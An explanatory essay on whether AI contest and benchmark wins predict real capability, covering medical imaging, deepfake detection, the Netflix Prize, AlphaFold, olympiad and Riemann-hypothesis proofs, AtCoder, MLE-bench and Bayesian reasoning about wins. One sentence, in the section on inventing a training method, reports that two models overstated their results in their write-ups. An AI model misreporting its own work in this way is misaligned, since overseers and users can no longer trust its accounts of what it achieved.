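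Most of the fall in the last row, from 93% to 35%, could have been predicted from the contest results, because fractures are much rarer in an emergency department than they were in the contest data. The contest organisers had asked hospitals for equal numbers of scans with and without fractures, but only 4% of the Toronto scans showed one. At that rate, if the models had found 87% of fractures and cleared 94% of the other scans, as they did in the contest, only about 40% of their alarms would have been correct.

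The contest scores also didn't show which models would perform best on the Toronto scans without dye. The models' AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.97 in the contest but between 0.79 and 0.92 on these scans. The winner scored 0.91, while the fifth-placed model scored 0.79 and found only 31% of the fractures. Only 55 of these scans had fractures, so smaller differences between models are unreliable. The Toronto hospital had also supplied scans of other patients to the contest, and the drops might be larger at a hospital with no such connection.

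*SpineMAE* cites figures from Harper and colleagues showing that a leading model from this contest failed differently in another test. On outside scans, it found 86% of fractures, about the same as before, but the share of fracture-free patients it cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

### Medical contests whose results held up

A 2020 RSNA contest was for models that detect blood clots in the lungs. In *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) ran the second-placed model on scans from 1,038 patients in Dresden. Its AUC was 0.94, higher than the 0.89 its developer had reported, and it recognised all 136 patients with clots in the main arteries. They also cite an outside test of the winning model, which reached an AUC of up to 0.96.

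The Dresden patients may have been easier to diagnose, because the researchers excluded anyone whose radiology report was ambiguous. The model also missed 45 of the 72 patients whose only clots were in the smallest branches of the arteries. The contest had left these clots out and concentrated on larger ones, so the model did well only on the larger ones.

The PANDA challenge drew 1,290 developers to build programs that grade prostate cancer in biopsy images. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten and colleagues (2022) measured how well a selection of the submitted programs agreed with specialist pathologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements lower the score more. The programs averaged about 0.93 on the contest's own validation images, 0.862 on images from other American sites and 0.868 on images from other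 European ones. Despite the drop, they still performed at the level of pathologists. Part of the drop may come from differences between pathologists, because different experts set the correct grades for each collection.

In a smaller contest to predict the course of head and neck cancer, scores fell on two of three outside datasets. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* reports that the top model stayed first on two of the three datasets and lost to a simpler model on the third.

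Models that never won a contest also tend to do worse at a new hospital. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review, compared scores on the original data and on outside data in 77 studies and found an average fall of 6%. Among the contest models, AUC fell by 5% for the mammography ensemble in Los Angeles and by 7% for the neck-fracture models on scans without dye. The review's average combines several measures, but the comparison gives no sign that scores fall less for contest winners than for other models.

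### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In December 2019 Facebook and its partners launched a Kaggle contest with $1 million in prizes. Entrants had to estimate the probability that a ten-second clip was a deepfake, here a video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best accuracy on the public test set was 82.56%, and that the winner, a different model, reached 65.18% on the private one. The winner had ranked fourth on the public set, and the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

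Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report a cleaner comparison in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*. Half of the 10,000 private test clips showed paid actors filmed for the project, like the training clips, and half came from the internet. The contest scored models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the correct answer. A model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69. The winner's log loss was 0.20 on the clips filmed for the project and 0.66 on the internet clips, which correspond to typical values of p of about 82% and 52%. On the internet clips, the winner therefore did little better than always answering 50%.

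The private clips of actors were also new to the model and showed people who had not appeared in training, so neither unfamiliar faces nor tuning to the public scores can explain much of the difference. The likely cause is that the videos Facebook commissioned differed from those people post online. The organisers had also added difficult material, such as make-up tutorials, so ordinary online videos might be somewhat easier.

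The top five entries ranked in nearly the opposite order on internet videos as on the contest's own footage. The team with the best score on the contest's footage had the worst on internet videos, where its log loss of 0.70 was slightly worse than answering 50% every time. This is partly a selection effect, because the five had almost equal totals, so an entry that did better on one half had to do worse on the other. Across all entries, however, models that did well on one kind of video tended to do well on the other.

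Dolhansky and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the contest data helps to detect real deepfakes. The best models had an AUC of 0.734 on internet videos, which is clearly better than chance but far too low for a usable filter. If the winner had been set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, 46% of its alarms would have been false. On a real platform, where the researchers say deepfakes may make up less than one video in a million, nearly all its alarms would be false.

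VentureBeat reported that Facebook planned to use the findings to improve its own detector, though Engadget did not expect the contest models to appear on the site soon. Later work found the same weakness in other detectors. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) tested leading methods on deepfakes that internet users had made and shared, and attributed the poor results to differences between those videos and the ones used in training.

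*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the contest's organisers rescored the top entries on a second, secret test set and saw no major changes in rank. This is good evidence that the leaders had not tuned their models to the first test set. Whether the models would work on videos in circulation depends on how closely the secret set resembles those videos.

### Maps of disaster damage

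After an earthquake or flood, rescue teams need to know which buildings have collapsed. In the xView2 contest of 2019, entrants used satellite images taken before and after disasters to grade the damage to each building on a four-level scale. The contest's dataset, xBD, became one of the most widely used in the field.

Seven years later, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, a review of the field, that human experts still produce most damage maps by inspecting the images themselves. They say models still have difficulty with disasters and regions that were not in their training data. Real emergencies are also less orderly than the datasets, because the first images may come from radar or a drone instead of an optical satellite, and there may be no earlier picture for comparison.

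Researchers don't agree on what a program should produce. Some programs label each pixel, some each building and others a square of the image. One common scale includes the category "possibly damaged", which describes the annotator's uncertainty more than the state of the building. High scores on two datasets may therefore reflect different skills. Cioppa and colleagues also criticise ranking methods by a single overall score.

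The continued use of experts doesn't prove that the best models would fail, because emergency services may be reluctant to rely on a program whose errors could send rescuers to the wrong street. The review discusses contests that keep users' data private, partly as a way to build trust between developers and the people who need the maps.

### The Netflix Prize

The winning program in the Netflix Prize met the contest's target, but Netflix never put it into service. In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-post business, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The contest measured accuracy by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Netflix's program had an error of 0.9525 stars on the final test set. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%.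 A rival team matched this score to four decimal places but submitted 20 minutes later.

Two Netflix employees, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained the decision on the company's technology blog in 2012. Netflix had tested some of the new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Customers were also now streaming films, so the company could see what they watched and when they stopped. Predicting star ratings had become a smaller part of choosing what to show them.

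Netflix used two of the 107 methods combined in the entry that won the contest's first annual progress prize, in 2007. One, matrix factorisation, describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The other was a neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Together they reduced the error to about 0.88, achieving roughly three quarters of the improvement that eventually won the grand prize. Netflix engineers still had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, up from 100 million in the contest, and to respond as customers added new ones.

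### AlphaFold at CASP14

The strongest case for trusting a contest win comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests how well programs can predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. The organisers collect sequences from laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, but have not published it. Entrants therefore can't look up the answers, and even the organisers may not have them when they release the sequences.

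One of CASP's main measures averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

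They also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after its training data was collected, leaving out those that closely resembled a training example. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, which was worse than at CASP14 but still about half the runner-up's error there.

Biologists began using the predictions almost at once. The group led by Andrei Lupas, a CASP14 assessor, had spent about ten years trying to interpret X-ray data on one protein. With AlphaFold's prediction, they solved the structure in half an hour. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024, two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

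The predictions have limits that the contest score did not show. Terwilliger and colleagues found that they typically differed from the laboratory structure by about 1 ångström, while two laboratory structures of the same protein typically differed by about 0.6. They recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis to check by experiment. AlphaFold 2 also gives one fixed shape for a protein, which often isn't enough to work out how the protein moves or how a drug would bind to it.

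### What made CASP14 informative

AlphaFold's win was good evidence because entrants could not have known the answers, the contest task was close to the real one, and AlphaFold won by a large margin. The other contests had only some of these features.

Secrecy does little to distinguish the successes from the failures, because the mammography, deepfake and Netflix organisers also hid their answers. Hiding the answers makes the score trustworthy, but the contest may still test the wrong task. CASP's secrecy was unusually strong, though, because its targets were newly solved proteins, whereas the mammography organisers took their test and training data from the same collection.

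The similarity between the contest task and the later use explains more. A biologist with a new protein sequence faces almost the same problem as a CASP entrant. The lung-clot model's task in Dresden was also close to its contest task, except for the smallest clots. The neck-fracture contest excluded a kind of scan that trauma centres handle every day, and half of the deepfake contest's private test came from a source unlike its training videos. Netflix's contest matched the company's business better in 2006 than in 2009. However, this similarity is easier to judge afterwards. The Los Angeles hospital used similar equipment and asked the same question as the DREAM organisers, yet the ensemble did worse there.

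A large margin matters most to someone choosing between first and second place. The top two deepfake entries had log losses of 0.4279 and 0.4284, and the leading Netflix teams tied, so neither result was a good reason to prefer the winner's method. The margin mattered less in the PANDA challenge, because a variety of programs worked on outside images. AlphaFold's margin was also large enough that its error could grow by half on new proteins and still be far smaller than any rival's error in the contest.

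## Olympiad, programming and engineering contests followed into research and work

Hospitals can check a contest-winning program by running it on their own scans. AI systems that win olympiads and programming contests are harder to follow into real work, because their developers soon replace them with newer ones. The best available approach is to compare AI's contest results in a field with its later performance on that field's real work.

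### Olympiad gold and research mathematics

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The model had no tools, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, in a note relayed by Willison, that the company had not trained it specifically for the olympiad. A year later, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, the lightest of the three in its family, scored 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

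Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the 2025 medals immensely impressive but thought they obviously did not make it clear that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. In a comment that Willison reproduced that July, Litt noted that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suggested that AI would meet the same obstacles in research as in many jobs, such as difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear, or might already have done so.

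AI had made small contributions to research before the medals. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematics problems. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and rewrite programs, and keeps the programs that score best. By late May 2025 it had slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36 and fallen short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

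Much larger results came in 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled the mathematician Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says this was again a general-purpose model, which it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In September, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the company's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a fatal flaw. The proof solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

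### Ten problems, then four thousand

A list of problems that an AI system solved is more informative if readers also know how many it failed to solve. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, reported new results on ten problems. It put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten, though Willison (2026) took the figure as the cost of each. Either sum is small compared with a mathematician's salary, but Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

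In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced publishable progress on about 9% of them.

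That is far below the 83% of marks that OpenAI's model earned at the 2025 olympiad, but nobody had solved the problems on OpenAI's list, and some may be beyond any known method. An olympiad committee, by contrast, knows that a talented teenager can solve each problem in a few hours. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. No mathematician guided the work step by step in those cases, so the model must have done much of the planning that Litt had expected to be an obstacle.

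Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". A proof still has to be connected to the rest of its field before others can use it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a known, regular series. The positions of the zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, and hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

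In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but that it improved a longstanding result on a related question, the minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that must lie on the critical line.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof, made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Alpöge published no conventional paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

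Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, which experts had already examined.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
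4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, which addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed.

The proof arrived 16 months after Litt's comment and surprised nearly everyone. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% probability that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Litt was therefore right that an olympiad medal gave little reason to expect a proof soon. But he had hedged his caution, and anyone who ignored the hedge would have badly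 underestimated what came next.

The proof also differs from a contest score because Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, while OpenAI's olympiad model worked alone. Claude failed in August and succeeded in November, but those two results don't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from an expert's guidance.

The olympiad did not cause the later results either. The same improvements in language models could have produced both the medals and the proofs, and AlphaEvolve's results show that AI could contribute to research without first winning a medal. The medals also did not predict which company would solve the most famous problem. In Chen's account of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the gold-level scores, but the Riemann proof came from a mathematician at Anthropic using the company's own model.

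### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating major problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve such problems in many fields. But they say solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding.

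The signatories argue that mathematicians used to solve a famous problem only when someone found a new idea. Others then discussed the idea, simplified it and eventually put it in textbooks, and students learned to do research along the way. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of new understanding. If an AI system produces solutions faster than anyone can study them, the number of solved problems can rise without a gain in understanding. The signatories also complain that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or giving proper credit to earlier work.

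Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed about the aim but not about the danger. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have always changed. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Communities of mathematicians learned to work with it, and Nguyen thinks they can do the same with proofs by AI.

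The Riemann proof, released two months later, is an extreme case of what the medallists feared. It is certainly correct, but nobody can explain it yet. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such ideas. Nguyen's precedent is only partly comparable, because human specialists wrote the classification and understood their own portions of it.

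The declaration's signatories concede that AI can do mathematics. Their declaration bears on whether solving problems shows progress in the subject. A company that needs a particular theorem can use a proof that no one understands, but such a proof doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true.

### AtCoder's finals

In programming, AI also went from nearly winning to clearly winning within a year. AtCoder's World Tour Finals bring together the best competitors from its contests. Competitors in the heuristic division work on one problem with no known perfect answer, while those in the algorithm division work on several problems with exact answers.

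In 2025 an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic final for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

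An AI system won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests before the next final. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its agent beat 804 human participants in four hours by combining several companies' models. The agent found a better approach than the one the problem setters had in mind.

In 2026 OpenAI's system beat every human in both AtCoder finals, heuristic and algorithm. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but OpenAI "completely demolished" the human competitors, Dębiak wrote (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). In the algorithm final the system solved all five problems, including two that observers considered exceptionally difficult (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026).

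OpenAI's sponsorship of the event is a weak reason to doubt the result. Programs score the entries automatically, and the choice of problem was meant to help the human finalists. The finalists also had a reason to try hard, since AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered 1,000,000 yen for first place and another 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to a winner who also beat the AI.

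### When code has to please a maintainer

An AtCoder program has served its purpose once it is scored, but most professional code has to fit into a larger program that other people will read and change for years. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to accept a contribution, and they can reject working code if it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or solves the problem in the wrong place.

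METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The agents could not revise their code in response to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the result understates what they could achieve in normal use. The fixes also came from models released before the 2026 finals. Even so, code can pass tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers, and AtCoder checks only whether it passes tests.

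Evidence on whether AI makes programmers faster is harder to interpret. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, before OpenAI's second place at AtCoder, so the result doesn't show whether the systems that won in 2026 would also slow programmers down. The developers' mistaken impression is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because many developers did not want to work without AI.

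### MLE-bench and old Kaggle contests

Machine learning engineers build and improve models, and so do Kaggle contestants. MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent receives the contest's description and data, writes code, trains models and submits predictions. The benchmark scores the predictions with the contest's own metric and checks whether they would have earned a medal on the human leaderboard.

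Many developers use MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version with 22 contests. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) lists the leading results as of June 2026. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro shared the top medal rate, 80.3%. The researchers' own agent, HASTE, used a less powerful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and won medals in 17 of the 22 contests (77.3%), including ten golds. It had 12 hours per contest and one graphics card, while human teams usually have months.

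The difference between 80.3% and 77.3% is less than one contest out of 22. Kim and colleagues say that gaps of under five points are within the noise, so the leaderboard doesn't show which of these agents is best.

The comparison with people also favours the agent. One of HASTE's stored lessons is that DeBERTa-v3, a language model, is the best starting point for classifying text within 12 hours. The agent applied this lesson to a 2017 Kaggle contest on matching horror stories to their authors. Microsoft released DeBERTa-v3 in 2021, so none of the human competitors could have used it. Winners of old contests have also often published their methods, which may be in the training data of an agent's language model.

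HASTE was built to carry lessons from one contest to another. With no stored lessons, it won medals in nine of the 22 contests (41%). The researchers then gave it general lessons from other contests and let it retry only the 13 it had failed. It won medals in eight of those, bringing its total to 17 (77%). Some of the rise may come from the second chance rather than the lessons, because luck on the retries could add medals but not take any away.

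In a separate experiment on eight contests, HASTE won medals in all eight when it received only the lessons relevant to each task, and in five when it received either every lesson at once or none. This comparison is fairer, but the difference is only three contests. If the lessons do help, the medal rate reflects the agent's accumulated experience as well as the underlying model's ability.

### Inventing a new training method

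A Kaggle medal usually requires choosing and combining known methods well, while research requires inventing new ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement over the old method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

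Two newer models had already learned of the human method in training. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so having learned of the method was not enough to reproduce its full benefit.

The human method is a demanding standard because people heard about it only after it worked. Many researchers presumably tried ideas that failed and never published them. A score of 15% therefore does not mean the model is 15% as good as a typical researcher, who might also have gained very little in the same time.

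*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents evidently failed for reasons other than writing and running the code, the part of the work that MLE-bench tests.

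### What might separate the fields

AI has done best where a program can check the answer, the task is short or the goal is exact. Any of these might explain why results in mathematics were ahead of those in machine learning research, but none fits all the evidence.

| Task | Is the goal exact? | How is the result checked? | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | Yes | People read the proof | Perfect score |
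| AtCoder finals | Yes | Automatically, at little cost | First place |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Automatically, by proof checkers | Proved, with expert guidance |
| Past Kaggle contests | Yes | Automatically, after training a model | Medals in about 80% |
| A new training method | Yes | By costly experiments | 15% of the human gain |
| Fixes for real software | Partly | Tests, then a maintainer's judgement | About half of passing fixes unacceptable |
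| Unpublished research questions | No | Expert judgement | Both rejected |

Automatic checking is the most popular explanation, but it does not fit every result. A developer can use a checker to reward a model during training, and an agent can use one to discard bad attempts while it works. Automatic checking is also one of the two conditions under which Chollet and colleagues consider current systems reliable. But OpenAI's olympiad model wrote its proofs without tools, and people had to check the solution to Erdős's problem. Checkers may have helped train those models, but they were not necessary during the task. The training-method test fits this explanation even less well, because experiments could measure each attempt and the models still gained little.

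The difficulty of each check might explain that failure. An agent can test a new AtCoder program in minutes, but to test a training method it has to train a model, and even then a small improvement may be luck. This version of the explanation fits the table better, but it is easy to refine an explanation after seeing the results.

The move from olympiad problems to research has produced evidence against the idea, suggested by Litt's comparison of hours with months, that length is the main difficulty. Mathematicians had failed to solve many of the problems in OpenAI's October release for far longer than a few months, yet most of the results came from one prompt. OpenAI also did better in AtCoder's two-day heuristic final in 2026 than in the ten-hour one in 2025, although its system had improved in between. The Riemann proof did take months, but an expert was in charge, so it is weak evidence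 that AI can manage a project of that length alone.

An exact goal seems to matter for software and for open-ended research, where someone has to decide what a good result is. A maintainer's standards are partly unwritten, and a research question may need to be reformulated halfway through. The Fields medallists' declaration raises the same difficulty in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof but has no agreed way to measure understanding. But Epoch AI's task had a clear goal, so a vague goal can't explain the low scores on it.

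The systems also differed between fields, since OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, while Epoch AI tested publicly available ones. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison because OpenAI says this model also solved open problems in mathematics. But OpenAI chose which successes to report, and the training-method test was a single task. Even OpenAI's stronger unreleased model produced no published result on about 91% of its 4,000 mathematics problems. If it did equally well on machine learning research problems, it would still fail most of them, so one failed task is little evidence that AI is worse at machine learning research than at mathematics.

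## How much a win should change an estimate of capability

However hard a contest is, a win is evidence of a wider ability only if systems with that ability win more often than systems without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, uses these two win rates to calculate how much a win should change the probability that a system has the ability.

### Bayes' rule for a contest win

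Let A be the claim that a system has some wider ability, such as doing research mathematics, and let W be a win. P(A) is the prior, the probability an observer gives to A before the contest. P(W | A) is the probability of a win if A is true, and P(W | not A) is the probability of a win if it is false. After a win, the probability of A becomes

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)].

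The rule is simpler with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the win = odds before the win × P(W | A) / P(W | not A).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the win is if the system has the ability than if it doesn't. Suppose an observer starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a system with the ability would win 80% of the time:

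| What the observer learns | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system won a contest that is fairly easy to win without the ability | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 40% |
| The system won a contest that is hard to win without the ability | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| The system entered ten independent contests of the harder kind and won at least one | nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |

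In the last row, a system without the ability loses all ten contests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so its developers have a 40% chance of at least one win to announce.

The top two rows differ only in how often a system wins without the ability. Luck, leaked questions, practice on similar problems and a helpful harness all make such wins more common, so they lower the likelihood ratio. A contest's difficulty for people doesn't determine the ratio, because the same problems may be easy for a system for reasons that don't apply to people.

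Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but an observer can roughly estimate P(W | not A), the probability of winning without the ability, from how close earlier systems that seemed to lack the ability came to winning.

### Contests that nobody reports

An observer who hears about one win and assumes there was only one entry will estimate 80% when the right estimate may be 38%. The complete record would be far more useful. With the figures above, each win multiplies the odds by 16 and each defeat multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. Three wins and seven defeats would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%, and it would take a fourth win to raise it above 20%. A developer with three wins in ten contests therefore has a strong incentive not to disclose the other seven results.

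Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tried to forecast how AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in the Lean language, would do. He noted that Google might publish its score only if the score was impressive, and he wasn't sure how to adjust for that.

Unreported failures matter less when luck could hardly produce a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372 problems in its October release. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 it had tried. If a system with no capacity for research had one chance in 100,000 of solving each problem, it would have only a 4% chance of solving any of the 4,000, so luck over many unreported attempts can't explain 234 solutions. The unreported failures do matter to a mathematician who wants to know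 whether the model will solve the next problem. Leech and colleagues contrast the 6% success rate in October with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, and someone who had seen only the earlier figure would greatly overestimate the model's chances.

### Burnham's odds before the 2025 olympiad

Burnham wrote about the olympiad before and after it took place. He started from AI's good performance in 2024, when AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, including one that almost no human contestant solved. But AlphaProof solved that problem with a long, tedious analysis of separate cases, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders.

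Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. If the problems are hard for people but solvable by brute force, a system can win gold without any new ability. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but only a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity, which implies a very low likelihood ratio. Even if every creative performance also earned gold, the medal alone would have raised the probability of creativity from 5% to only about 7% (0.05/0.70).

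He expected less of general-purpose language models, the best of which could solve two of the six problems in a comparable American contest. He gave a 60% chance that at least one of them would solve three olympiad problems, and a 5% chance that one would produce either a creative solution or a solution to problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

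Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then solved problems 1 to 5. These included problem 3, so the event Burnham had given a 5% chance technically happened, but problem 3 was unusually easy that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why he considers the medals uninformative.

He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. AI had already solved problems rated above 25. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

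If one assumes for simplicity that a system solves every problem up to some limit and none beyond it, the scores would have been:

| Hardest rating the system can solve | Problems solved in 2025 | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 28 |
| 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 45 | 5 | 35 |
| 50 | 6 | 42 |

A system that can solve problems up to a difficulty of 30 and a much stronger one that can solve them up to 45 would both have scored 35 points, just enough for gold. The score therefore can't help distinguish the two, since the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

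Models that were already on sale also came fairly close. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the best of four attempts, solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on the two rated 15. The model selected each attempt from 32 drafts. Burnham also read the winning proofs and found little new in them. On the easiest problem, where a person can see the key step from a diagram, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra instead.

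### Whether the general-purpose model was the news

The most common reply was that the score mattered less than how the models got it. AlphaProof could only prove theorems, whereas OpenAI's entry was a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without tools. Burnham partly agreed. Before the contest he had written that a medal for a language model would show that such models had improved at proofs, and afterwards he called the models' reliability a real accomplishment. The models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs, even though no program can check a proof written in prose.

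Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states its claim. Suppose the claim is that AI can solve hard problems creatively. A system with that ability might have had a 95% chance of winning gold, and one without it a 70% chance, because five of the problems were manageable. The medal then raises an estimate that the claim is true from 20% to about 25%. Now suppose the claim is that a general-purpose language model can write long proofs reliably. If the corresponding chances are 70% and 2%, the same medal raises the estimate from 20% to about 90%. These inputs are guesses, but one result can easily be weak evidence for one claim and strong evidence for another.

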